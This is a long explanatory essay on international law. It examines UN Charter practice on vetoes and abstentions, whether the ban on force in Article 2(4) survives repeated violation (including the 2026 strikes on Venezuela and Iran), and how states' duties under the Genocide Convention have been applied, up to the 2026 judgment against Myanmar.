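The UN has never formally suspended or expelled a member. Under Article 5, the Assembly may suspend a member's rights if the Council has taken preventive or enforcement action against it, and under Article 6 it may expel a member that has "persistently violated" the Charter's principles. Both require a recommendation from the Council, so a permanent member can veto either measure against itself or a state it supports. The UN came closest to expelling a member in October 1974, when ten Council members voted to expel South Africa but Britain, France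 and the United States vetoed the draft. The Assembly then refused to accept the credentials of South Africa's delegates, which kept the country out of its sessions until 1994. This effectively suspended South Africa without following Article 5, and its legality is doubtful.

Under Article 99, the Secretary-General can bring a threat to peace before the Security Council without anyone's consent. Hammarskjöld did so over the Congo in 1960. António Guterres invoked the article in December 2023 over the war in Gaza, for the first time since taking office in 2017, and two days later the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding a ceasefire. Invoking the article only gets a matter discussed. The article is also less neglected than its few formal uses suggest, because Secretaries-General can warn the Council without citing it, and any UN member can raise a dispute under Article 35.

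Probably none of these powers has lapsed. A state or official with a choice does not give it up by choosing the same way for eighty years, unless everyone concerned agrees that the choice no longer exists.

### How an abstention stopped being a veto

Under Article 27(3), the Council's substantive decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this means an abstention by any of the five would block a decision. Since its first years, however, the Council has let decisions pass despite such abstentions, so a permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to stop it can abstain. China abstained on the resolution that authorised force against Iraq in 1990, and China and Russia both abstained on the one for Haiti in September 2026.

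South Africa challenged the practice in the Namibia case. In 1970 the Council asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, the only time it has done so, and South Africa argued that the request was invalid because the Soviet Union and Britain had abstained. The Court disagreed, holding that the Council's members, including the permanent ones, had consistently treated a voluntary abstention as no obstacle to adopting a resolution, and that the UN's members generally accepted this. The practice had also continued unchanged after members amended Article 27 in 1965 as part of enlarging the Council.

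This is an example of subsequent practice, meaning what the parties do in applying a treaty, which lawyers use as evidence of what they agree it means. The change came close to an amendment, because a state that declines to vote would not normally be described as "concurring". But the Council still applies the provision at every substantive vote, and a permanent member can still block any decision by voting against it. The new reading reduced the rights of the permanent members, who had adopted it themselves. By contrast, a duty that ends through disuse no longer applies at all, and the states it protected must be shown to have given up that protection.

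### The duty to abstain

Another duty in the same article has come close to that fate. In decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes under Chapter VI, and in certain decisions about regional settlement, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". The drafters did not want states to judge their own cases, but they did not extend this duty to decisions under Chapter VII.

States at first obeyed the duty to abstain. Security Council Report finds eight recorded cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, four of them by India. The legal scholar Enrico Milano counted 16 failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990. Argentina expressly cited the rule in 1960, when it did not vote on a resolution about Israel's seizure of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Compliance has been extremely rare since then.

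When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the planned referendum in Crimea in March 2014, no Council member said in its explanation of vote that Russia should have abstained. The other permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their freedom to vote on their own future disputes. Liechtenstein did object, in the General Assembly, and complaints grew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in September 2024, members called for full adherence to Article 27(3).

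Akira Kato, quoted in the same study, concludes that there is no tacit agreement to end the rule, so parties to a dispute must still abstain. Recent complaints are not enough to prove this, because a duty that had already lapsed by 2014 would not revive because some states wanted it back. Better evidence is that a state can easily avoid the rule without denying it, by saying that the matter is a "situation" and not a "dispute", that it isn't a party, or that the draft falls under Chapter VII, and these excuses make sense only if the rule exists. Milano also rejected the view that the rule had lapsed through disuse (desuetude), because there were other explanations for the votes. The 2024 consensus makes it harder still for a permanent member to claim that everyone has abandoned the duty.

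A ruling from the ICJ could clarify the rule, and the Assembly could ask for one without the Council's approval. Sponsors of resolutions might also help by saying when they are acting under Chapter VI. But at least on the Charter's text, the duty did not apply to the American veto of 1986, because Article 94 is in Chapter XIV.

### What the General Assembly does instead

The Assembly found a way around the veto during the Korean War. The Council recommended military help for South Korea in June 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet Union returned in August and could then block further action. In November the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which allows it to recommend collective measures if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. These measures can include force where there has been a breach of the peace or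 an act of aggression. The Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours.

Nine Council members can send a matter to the Assembly in this way, and no member can veto the vote because it is procedural. The Council has done so eight times, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022, forty years after the previous time. The Assembly has started the procedure itself five times, most recently in 1997 over the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory, and it has reconvened the resulting session repeatedly since October 2023.

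The Assembly cannot bind members to act, as the Security Council can. It has recommended force under the procedure only once, in 1951 over Korea, and scholars disagree about whether that added anything to what the Security Council had already approved. Other bodies can still act on the Assembly's recommendations. Its condemnations did not make Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but in November 2022 it recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused there, and the Council of Europe set one up six months later.

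Practice has also loosened Article 12, which forbids the Assembly to make recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. The Assembly now regularly addresses conflicts that the Council is also considering. Since it also meets throughout the year, it seldom needs Uniting for Peace to get around a veto. In 2016, for example, it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria without using that procedure.

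In April 2022 the Assembly decided that its president must call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. The resolution passed by consensus, with France, Britain and the United States among its 83 sponsors. Permanent members do not have to explain their vetoes at these debates, but every one that has cast a veto has chosen to speak. The Assembly had held thirteen such debates by the end of 2025. They have not obviously made vetoes rarer. In 2024 permanent members blocked seven draft resolutions, the most since 1986.

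## Has the Charter's ban on force survived repeated violation?

The ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter still binds states, although they have broken it many times and the veto has often kept the Security Council from responding. Even governments that attack other countries nearly always claim to have respected the ban. The change in how other governments react is more worrying, because in 2026 many declined to say whether an ally's war was legal.

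### What Article 2(4) forbids

Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. According to Schachter's *The Right of States to Use Armed Force* (1984), the Charter refers to "force" rather than "war" because governments in the 1930s had often fought without declaring war or calling the fighting a war. A single air raid can therefore violate the article, whether it hits an army base or a data centre.

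The Charter allows two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Other states may join in collective self-defence if the victim asks for help. A state acting in self-defence must report to the Council immediately. Many lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack, though Article 51 does not mention this. Much of the argument about particular wars is over how close an attack has to be.

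Some governments have argued that the article's wording allows a third exception, for force that aims neither to take territory nor to overthrow a government. In 1946 Britain swept mines from Albanian waters without permission and said it was only securing its right of passage. The ICJ rejected that defence in 1949. Schachter adds that the argument has very little support, because states often believe their rights have been violated and the argument would let them use force each time.

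### Franck's argument and Henkin's reply

The American international lawyer Thomas Franck argued in *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970) that states had killed the Charter's ban on force. He reviewed the interventions of the previous two decades and the excuses that governments had made for them. A government could describe almost any operation as self-defence, and usually no impartial body established the facts. Regional solidarity was another excuse. When the United States sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965, President Lyndon Johnson said that the goal was to prevent another Communist state in the hemisphere. The Soviet Union made much the same argument when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, claiming that that country's fate concerned all the socialist countries.

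*What Happens Now?* (Franck, 2003) quotes the essay's conclusion that national self-interest, particularly that of the superpowers, "has usually won out over treaty obligations".

Louis Henkin, another American international lawyer, replied in 1971 that it was too early to declare the ban dead. He accepted that it was in grave condition, but said it had set a standard for how states behave and had deterred some violations.

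The two men were arguing mainly about whether the rule restrains states, which is very hard to measure. Franck's list consists of failures, and governments that decide against war seldom say the Charter was the reason. Neither argument shows that the rule has ended in law. That would have required the UN's members to agree to abandon it, and in 1970 they were still accusing one another of breaking it.

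In November 2002, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, the American law professor Michael Glennon argued in the *New York Times* that states had violated the ban so often that it no longer bound them, so an attack without the Security Council's approval would be lawful. Kohen, in *Is the U.S. Practice of Using Force Changing International Law?*, called this a radical claim without a solid basis in legal reasoning. The American and British governments did not use it. In March 2003 they argued that Iraq had broken the ceasefire terms of 1991, which revived the Council's earlier authorisation of force. Their argument was weak, but they preferred it to Glennon's even as they prepared to invade, which is some evidence that the ban had survived.

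Franck later argued against Glennon in their *Correspondence*, writing that only legitimate institutions and processes, not a state trying to escape the law, can declare that a law has lapsed through disuse. Glennon protested that he had never advised anyone to break valid rules, and that pointing out how violations erode a rule is different from encouraging them.

### Why an excuse can confirm a rule

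The International Court of Justice addressed repeated violation in *Nicaragua v. United States*, its 1986 judgment on American support for the contra rebels. A US reservation prevented the Court from applying the Charter directly, so it had to decide whether customary law contained a similar ban. Custom depends on what states do, and states had fought many wars since 1945.

The Court held in paragraph 186 that a customary rule does not need perfect obedience, as long as states generally comply and generally treat departures as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. When a state appears to break the rule but defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within it, its attitude serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the defence fails. The United States had done this by relying on collective self-defence. The Court added that the customary ban does not depend on the Charter's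 system of collective security, or on the troops members were supposed to provide under Article 43. The Council's failures therefore do not release states from the ban.

A rule can still fail the Court's test, even though both obedience and excuses for disobedience count as confirming it. The Court also required general compliance and objections from other states, and either can be missing. Bad excuses can also weaken the ban. If enough governments accept that a distant threat justifies self-defence, the ban will survive with a much larger exception.

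Schachter gives a practical reason to take even insincere excuses seriously. Governments offer them to win support at home and cooperation abroad. An excuse works only if it is believable, so needing one puts some limit on what governments can do.

An attacker that gives no legal reason for using force neither confirms nor rejects the rule. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites linked to chemical weapons. Britain published a legal case based on humanitarian intervention, which few other states accept, while the United States and France offered no comparable case. After those strikes, Kress returned to Franck's question in *On the Principle of Non-Use of Force in Current International Law*. When an attacker offers no legal reason, evidence that the rule survives has to come from other states. If they call the attack a breach, the rule still works as a standard.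 If they also say nothing, the attack starts to look like a precedent.

### The Kellogg-Briand Pact

The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, a predecessor of the Charter's ban, failed much more obviously. Its parties condemned war as a way of settling disputes and renounced it "as an instrument of national policy". The Pact had no enforcement clause and created no court. Germany, Italy and Japan joined, but Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany attacked Poland in 1939.

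At Nuremberg, prosecutors nevertheless relied on the Pact to charge German leaders with waging aggressive war. The defence objected that the Pact did not call war a crime or set any punishment. The tribunal answered that the 1907 Hague rules on warfare did neither, yet courts had long punished soldiers for violating them. It held that a war in breach of the Pact was illegal and that those who planned and waged it were committing a crime. It convicted twelve defendants of crimes against peace. Many lawyers have criticised the move from an illegal act by a state to a crime by its leaders as retroactive punishment. But the tribunal had no doubt that the Pact still bound Germany after a decade of violations.

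Yale professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the Pact also changed how states behave. Before it, a state could lawfully keep what it won in a war. By their count, territorial conquests occurred about once every ten months between 1816 and 1928, and an average state had a 1.33 per cent chance of losing territory this way in any year. After 1948, conquests occurred about once every four years, and the annual chance fell to 0.17 per cent.

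The main criticism is that conquest continued at nearly the old rate for twenty years after 1928, and by the time it declined, much else had changed. Nuclear weapons had made major wars far more dangerous, the United States was protecting many countries, and foreign territory had become harder to hold and less profitable. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the victors of 1945 returned most of the land seized since 1928, though the Soviet Union kept some of its gains. This supports the idea that states had stopped recognising conquest, but it also suggests that the rule depended on the victors' armies to enforce it. The political scientist Dan Altman found in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries have become rare since 1945, while states have continued to seize small pieces of territory. The law probably contributed to the decline, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the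 other changes.

In *Dystopian International Law*, Milanovic (2026) doubts that better drafting would have saved the Pact. He blames the Second World War on the collapse of the political support that any such rule needs.

### The votes on Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a direct challenge to the ban, because Russia denied that Ukraine was a real country and later annexed parts of it. Russia still argued that the invasion was legal. It recognised two separatist regions as states, claimed to be acting in collective self-defence with them under Article 51, and accused Ukraine of genocide.

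In March 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and five voted against. In *Article 2(4) and Authoritarian International Law*, Ginsburg (2022) argues that this response strengthened the ban on force. Many of the 141 were not democracies, and even some of Russia's authoritarian partners distanced themselves from it because they were also worried about their own borders. In October, 143 states condemned Russia's annexations of Ukrainian territory.

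The majority later shrank. A resolution of February 2025 that again called for Russia's withdrawal passed by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions, and the United States voted against it alongside Russia. This was a serious loss of political support for Ukraine, but it is poor evidence that the law has changed, because the United States did not claim that states may annex their neighbours. It was trying to broker a settlement and did not want to blame Russia.

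Ginsburg also distinguishes conquest from force used to change a government. States have rejected conquest fairly consistently since 1945, and most of the exceptions, such as Morocco's seizure of Western Sahara, involved territory whose status was new or contested. The record on regime change is less clear. The United States overthrew governments in Grenada and Iraq and did not try to annex either country. The two American operations of 2026 also fall under regime change, where the record is weaker.

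### The raid on Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, killed dozens of people and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Davit Khachatryan, *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, Center for International Policy, 2026). The United States announced that it would "run" the country until a new government took over. The administration presented the raid as law enforcement against drug trafficking and said it was consistent with international law. It also relied on a 1989 memorandum in which the Justice Department argued that the Constitution does not require the president to comply with the UN Charter.

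The memorandum concerns only domestic law, so it is no defence under the Charter. The law enforcement label is a little closer to the kind of excuse the Court discussed in 1986, since it implies that an ordinary attack would have needed a better reason. But a state's police powers normally stop at its border, and Article 2(4) has no exception for using military force to arrest a foreign president.

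UN human rights experts called the raid a "grave" and "deliberate" breach of Article 2(4), according to Briefly's *UN rules ban use of force* (2026). The Security Council held an emergency meeting, but nobody proposed a resolution, and the United States could have vetoed one.

### The war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, two days after American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva and agreed to continue talks. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

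This time the United States formally claimed self-defence. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) described the attack as the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict with Iran, and said that the United States was defending both itself and Israel. The letter lists hostile acts going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979, cites Iran's missile production and nuclear programme, and says that peaceful measures had failed. Israel likewise described its conflict with Iran as ongoing.

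In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen point out an obvious weakness in the argument about an ongoing conflict. Israel and Iran had stopped fighting under a ceasefire in June 2025, and if hostility that continues after a ceasefire counts as an armed attack, a state can restart a war with an old enemy whenever it likes. President Trump said that Iran had been about to attack first, but the White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack. In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), a former drafter of such letters to the Security Council called the American letter "unserious".

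Iran also invoked Article 51 and struck back, including at other states in the region. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Opinio Juris, 2026) points out that the two sides could not both have been right at the outset, because there is no right of self-defence against self-defence. Iran's claim was much stronger than its attackers', but it did not justify strikes on neighbours that had not attacked it. On 11 March the Security Council voted thirteen to none, with China and Russia abstaining, to demand that Iran stop attacking those neighbours.

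Many of the attackers' allies avoided the question of legality. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) collects the first statements. Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part and did not condemn the strikes. Canada and Australia supported American action to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. All five had voted the same week for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said classifying the events under international law would have little effect. Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation broke the rules but called it justified.

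Other governments did object. Spain condemned the attack, Italy later rejected its legality, and France criticised it on legal grounds while blaming Iran for the wider escalation. China and Russia condemned the attack outright. The African Union condemned both it and Iran's response.

### What lawyers concluded in 2026

Most international lawyers who wrote about the attack on Iran thought it was illegal. More than a hundred experts said in an open letter, reproduced in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn* (2026), that the strikes "clearly violated" the Charter. But Ku notes in *After Iran, international law no longer fits reality* that some lawyers think attacks by Iranian-backed militias can justify self-defence against Iran itself.

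They disagreed more about what the mild reactions meant. Shany and Cohen suggest that policymakers increasingly doubt whether the law offers a workable answer to serious threats. Some governments may have treated the war as "illegal but legitimate", a phrase from the debate over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. Others may think that a state facing destruction can act outside the usual limits. Shany and Cohen see dangers in both ideas but fear that the rules will keep weakening if the Council cannot deal with threats like Iran's.

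*Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a 2026 reply in Just Security, rejects this reading. A state that breaks a customary rule to change it has to propose a new rule for everyone, and neither attacker did. They did not say that Iran, or any other state that feels threatened, could do the same, and they did not seek approval from the Security Council or the General Assembly. The reply argues that the attackers thought the ban should not apply to them, and that their allies were afraid of Trump or liked the likely result. It still warns that the ban could fall into desuetude, with terrible consequences, if governments condemn only their adversaries.

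The reply makes the stronger legal argument. Silence from an ally that depends on American protection is weak evidence of consent, and Belgium's statement confirms the rule, because its minister called the operation a violation. The record shows nothing close to an agreement among UN members to give up the ban. The larger risk is to the limits on self-defence. Khachatryan points out that if governments accept an attack justified by weapons the target might build later, any state could use the same argument against a neighbour it distrusts.

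A further problem is that Trump has said he does not need international law and that only his "own morality" constrains him. But the formal letter to the Council still invokes Article 51, so the United States has not officially rejected the rule. A government that stopped sending such letters would break with the rule much more radically. Milanovic expects the international order to change and partly collapse, but not to disappear, and considers the fate of the ban on force the most important question in that change.

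### What peremptory status adds

Most scholars regard the ban as a peremptory norm, as *Questioning the Peremptory Status of the Prohibition of the Use of Force* acknowledges before challenging that view. In 1986 the International Court of Justice quoted the International Law Commission, which had called the ban a conspicuous example of such a norm. The majority view is open to challenge because the ban has exceptions and a government can invite foreign troops in, which makes it hard to say exactly what states can never agree to change. Some lawyers therefore think that only the ban on aggression, the most serious form of illegal force, is peremptory.

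If the ban is peremptory, it is much harder to end through disuse. The UN's members could abandon an ordinary treaty duty by tacit agreement, but under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention only a new peremptory norm, accepted by states as a whole, can modify an existing one. Johnston (2022), in *The impact of the coexistence of multiple norms from different sources*, examines what it would take to change rules on force that exist in several sources of law at once. A new custom allowing preventive war, for example, would still leave the text of Article 2(4) in place.

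The ban's peremptory status also affects other states. A treaty that allowed two countries to invade a third would be void, and an attacker could not plead necessity. Under the Commission's articles on state responsibility, all other states must cooperate by lawful means to end a serious breach, and must not recognise the resulting situation or help maintain it. The General Assembly asked states not to recognise Russia's annexation of Ukrainian territory. If the attack on Iran was also a serious breach, the same duties applied to the attackers' allies, and Canada's and Australia's statements of support are hard to reconcile with them.

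## What have the Genocide Convention's duties required in practice?

For about forty years, the Genocide Convention had very little effect on relations between states. Its parties had promised to prevent and punish genocide, but hardly any government relied on that promise against another until Bosnia sued what is now Serbia in 1993. The ICJ has since found two states in breach. In 2007 it held that Serbia had failed to prevent a genocide by Bosnian Serb forces and had failed to help punish it. In November 2026 it held that Myanmar had itself committed genocide. These cases have made a vague duty fairly definite. But both judgments came years after the killings, and Myanmar's leader has said that his government will carry out only what it considers appropriate.

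### What the parties promised

Under Article II, genocide means any of five acts committed "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. These are killing its members, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, imposing measures to prevent births, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. The drafters left out political groups.

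Lawyers call this aim specific intent, and it separates genocide from other mass crimes. An army that massacres villagers to frighten the rest into leaving has probably committed crimes against humanity. It has committed genocide only if it also meant to destroy the villagers' group, or a substantial part of it. Governments rarely write such an aim down, so judges usually have to infer it from what soldiers and officials did.

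Article I contains the two main duties, to prevent genocide and to punish it. The later articles deal mostly with punishment. Parties must punish rulers, officials and private individuals (Article IV) and pass laws with effective penalties (Article V). Under Article VI, trials take place in the state where the crime happened, or before an international criminal court whose jurisdiction the parties concerned have accepted. Of the later articles, only Article VIII deals with prevention, by allowing any party to call on UN organs to act.

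No article of the Genocide Convention expressly forbids a state to commit genocide. Serbia argued that the Convention required states only to pass laws and to prosecute or extradite suspects. The International Court of Justice disagreed because, according to its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), it would be paradoxical if states had to prevent genocide by others but could commit it through their own forces.

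Article IX lets a party take disputes about the Convention to the Court. More than a dozen states have reservations to it, including the United States, China and India. The Soviet Union withdrew its reservation in 1989; otherwise Ukraine could not have used Article IX to sue Russia. A reservation can also keep a state out of other countries' cases. Daily Maverick's *Don’t hold your breath* (2026) reports that when 33 states asked to intervene in Ukraine's case, the Court turned away only the United States at the first stage, because of its reservation.

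The clause covers only the Convention, so the Court cannot use it to rule on war crimes or crimes against humanity, even when the rules concerned are peremptory. A government that wants a hearing about a massacre therefore has a strong reason to call it genocide.

### Four decades of disuse

The Convention entered into force in January 1951. It relied on the courts of the state where a genocide happened to punish those responsible, but that state is often the one committing the genocide, and no international criminal court existed to hold the trials instead. Governments also did little to carry out the duty to prevent genocide, although that duty did not depend on such a court.

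Pakistan brought the first case under Article IX in 1973, to stop India from handing over 195 prisoners of war whom Bangladesh planned to try for genocide. It dropped the case within months. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million people in Cambodia between 1975 and 1979. Cambodia was a party to the Convention with no reservation to Article IX, but no state sued it. In the early 1990s, Human Rights Watch tried and failed to find a government willing to take Iraq to the Court over its 1988 campaign against the Kurds.

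This record has one element of desuetude, since governments repeatedly had occasion to use the Convention and did not. But there is no sign that the parties thought their duties had ended. Britain joined in 1970, China in 1983 and the United States in 1988, and the last two entered reservations to exclude the Court's jurisdiction. Governments do not usually write reservations to a treaty they think has lapsed. Cold War alliances, and reluctance to damage relations by accusing another state of genocide, explain the disuse better.

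### Rwanda and Darfur

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government, army and militias killed several hundred thousand people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Rwanda was a party to the Convention and held a seat on the Security Council. Two weeks into the killing, the Council voted to cut the peacekeeping force in Rwanda from about 2,500 to 270.

Pentagon officials warned in a discussion paper of 1 May that a finding of genocide in Rwanda could commit the American government to "actually 'do something'". Later that month, State Department officials advised that acknowledging acts of genocide would have no particular legal consequences, since the Convention left prosecution to Rwanda's courts or an international tribunal. But in June the department's spokeswoman, Christine Shelly, would still say only that "acts of genocide", rather than genocide, had occurred.

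The Pentagon paper is some evidence that the United States feared its duty under the Convention. Critics often quote it as proof, but the government may have feared public pressure more than the law. The episode also shows that if the duty begins only when a government says "genocide", a government that does not want to act has a good reason not to say it.

States acted on the Convention's duty to punish genocide sooner than on its duty to prevent it. The Security Council set up a tribunal for Rwanda in November 1994. In September 1998 the tribunal convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, a local mayor, in the first genocide trial before an international court. Two days later it sentenced Jean Kambanda, who had led the government during the killings and had pleaded guilty, to life in prison. In 2001 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted a Bosnian Serb general, Radislav Krstić, of genocide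 for the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. The appeal judges later reduced his conviction to aiding and abetting genocide but confirmed that the massacre was genocide.

Sudan's army and allied militias had been attacking the non-Arab peoples of Darfur, in western Sudan, since 2003. On 9 September 2004 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told a Senate committee that they had committed genocide, but added that "no new action is dictated by this determination". He also asked the UN to investigate, a rare use of Article VIII of the Convention. A UN commission reported in January 2005 that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide, but that crimes just as serious had taken place. The Security Council then referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court. In 2010 the court issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, on genocide charges, but Sudan did not hand him over.

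After the remark, Powell went on to say that the United States was already doing everything it could. If that was true, calling the situation genocide would not have required it to do more. The remark then did not mean that the duty to prevent was empty, though many people took it as an admission of that. But a government's assurance about its own conduct is weak evidence, and the American reservation to Article IX meant that no other state could put the claim before the ICJ.

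### What Serbia should have done

In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the Court finally explained what the duty to prevent requires. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, an enclave under UN protection, and killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys. Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, had financed and supplied that army and paid some of its officers.

The International Court of Justice agreed that the massacre was genocide but did not hold Serbia responsible for committing it. It found that the killers were not part of the Yugoslav state, did not depend on it completely, and had not acted on its instructions or under its effective control. Bosnia's claim of complicity also failed, because a state is complicit only if it helps the perpetrators knowing that they intend to destroy the group. The Bosnian Serb command had decided to kill the men shortly before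 the massacre, which took place mainly between 13 and 16 July, and Bosnia could not prove conclusively that anyone had told Belgrade about the decision.

The duty to prevent requires much less knowledge. It begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. From then on, a state that has means likely to deter the suspected perpetrators must use them as far as circumstances permit. The duty applies even if genocide is not certain and no government has declared it. Under this reading, American officials in 1994 could not have avoided the duty by avoiding the word "genocide".

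The Court treated this as a duty of due diligence, which means a state must use "all means reasonably available" but need not succeed. A state breaches the duty if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped. It cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have stopped a genocide that one alone could not. Calling on the UN under Article VIII is not enough if the state could also act itself.

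How much a state must do depends mainly on its capacity to influence the people committing or threatening genocide, which depends partly on its distance from the events and its political and other links with those people. Suppose a militia is threatening a minority in a country near Alba and Corvia. If Corvia lends the militia money and trains its officers, while Alba only has an embassy in the capital, Corvia must do far more than Alba. The Court added that states may act only within international law, so the duty does not permit an invasion that the UN Charter forbids.

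A state can be held responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, so a state that ignores a grave warning has not breached the Convention if no genocide follows. The Court also said that it was interpreting only this Convention, since other treaties, such as those on torture and terrorist bombings, word their duties to prevent differently.

Serbia's failure was fairly clear by this standard. No other party had comparable influence over the Bosnian Serbs. In 1993 the Court had ordered Serbia to ensure that forces under its influence did not commit genocide. On 14 July 1995 the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, went to Belgrade and pressed President Slobodan Milošević to obtain access to Srebrenica for aid agencies. The American general Wesley Clark later testified that Milošević had told him about warning the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to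 do this". Milošević denied saying so. Serbia could not show that it had taken any step to prevent the massacre, and the Court did not believe it had been powerless.

The Court read the duty to punish more narrowly. Article VI requires a state to try genocide committed on its own territory, and Srebrenica is in Bosnia, so Serbia did not have to hold trials. It did have to cooperate with the Yugoslav tribunal, as it had promised in the Dayton peace agreement of December 1995. Plentiful evidence suggested that Mladić had spent long periods in Serbia while the authorities failed to do what they reasonably could to arrest him. *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof* (Gattini, 2007) reports a vote of twelve to three for the findings on prevention and punishment. The Court also held that Serbia had breached the 1993 orders.

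Bosnia received no compensation. Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes* explains that the Court saw no evidence that the genocide had resulted from Serbia's failure to use its influence. The Court treated its finding of breach as sufficient redress for that failure and ordered Serbia to hand over suspects. Serbia arrested Mladić in 2011, but the judgment was only part of the reason, because the European Union had made cooperation with the tribunal a condition of progress towards membership.

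A state that doesn't try to prevent genocide breaches its duty even if its efforts would probably have failed, but it owes compensation only if they would probably have worked. Hardly any victim can prove that, so a state can usually breach the duty without having to pay.

### A claimant from another continent

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine State, where about 815,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, lived. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia, a small West African country, had no direct connection with the crimes it alleged. Its justice minister, who had worked at the Rwanda tribunal, brought a case against Myanmar in November 2019 with the backing of the 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

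Myanmar objected that the organisation was the real claimant, that no dispute existed when The Gambia sued, and that The Gambia had suffered no injury. It also relied on its reservation to Article VIII. In 2022 the Court rejected three of the four objections unanimously and the other by 15 votes to 1 (Human Rights Watch, 2022). Neither state had a reservation to Article IX (*The Gambia v. Myanmar*, 2022). Myanmar's reservation to Article VIII made no difference, because that article concerns political organs of the UN and does not control access to the Court.

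The Court's most important ruling in the Myanmar case was that the Convention's duties are *erga omnes partes*, meaning they are owed to all parties in a common interest. Any party may therefore sue over a breach, even if the breach did not specially affect it. Judge Xue Hanqin, the lone dissenter, did not think that a common interest gave an unaffected state standing to sue (Han 2022, *ICJ Asserts Jurisdiction in Myanmar Genocide Case*). Her view is closer than the majority's to the Court's 1966 decision to dismiss the claims of Ethiopia and Liberia over Namibia.

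Without this rule, there might have been no state able to bring a case over the treatment of the Rohingya. Bangladesh was the most affected of the other states, but it has a reservation to Article IX. In many genocides the victims are the perpetrator's own citizens, so no other state suffers a direct injury.

But the rule only widens the group of states that can sue. It does not give the Court jurisdiction over a state that has excluded it. Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates failed for this reason in 2025, even though Sudan was directly affected. The Emirates deny Sudan's accusations.

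### The judgment against Myanmar

On 19 November 2026, the Court held by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide. In 2015, it rejected the genocide claims that Croatia and Serbia had brought against each other because neither had proved intent.

Myanmar said that it was fighting insurgents. The Court accepted that a Rohingya armed group had attacked at least 30 security posts on 25 August 2017, the day the operations began. It also found that soldiers had killed Rohingya civilians on a large scale and committed widespread sexual violence, and that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the acts that counted as genocide were killings, serious bodily and mental harm, and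 measures to prevent births. The Court did not find that Myanmar had imposed living conditions meant to destroy the group, and it rejected a separate claim that Myanmar had publicly incited private people to commit genocide.

The hardest issue was intent. The Court kept its strict test, under which evidence of genocide must be "fully conclusive" and the intent to destroy must be the only reasonable inference. But it considered the evidence as a whole, including discriminatory laws, hate speech by the military, the burning of villages and attacks on children. It also drew inferences more freely on matters that only Myanmar could have clarified, because Myanmar had refused to let investigators in. It concluded that neither counter-insurgency nor a wish to punish or expel the Rohingya could explain all of this conduct. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide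 Case* (2026), the Court added that an intent to destroy a group can exist alongside a military aim.

The six dissenters thought the majority had not ruled out the other explanations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) also identifies proof of intent as the main disagreement. In *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), Cohen and Shany warn that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this will not necessarily strengthen the Convention. The Court's account of destroying a group adds to the concern because it is not limited to killing the members or ending their reproduction. Earlier decisions had interpreted destruction as physical or biological, as Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”* (2026) discusses.

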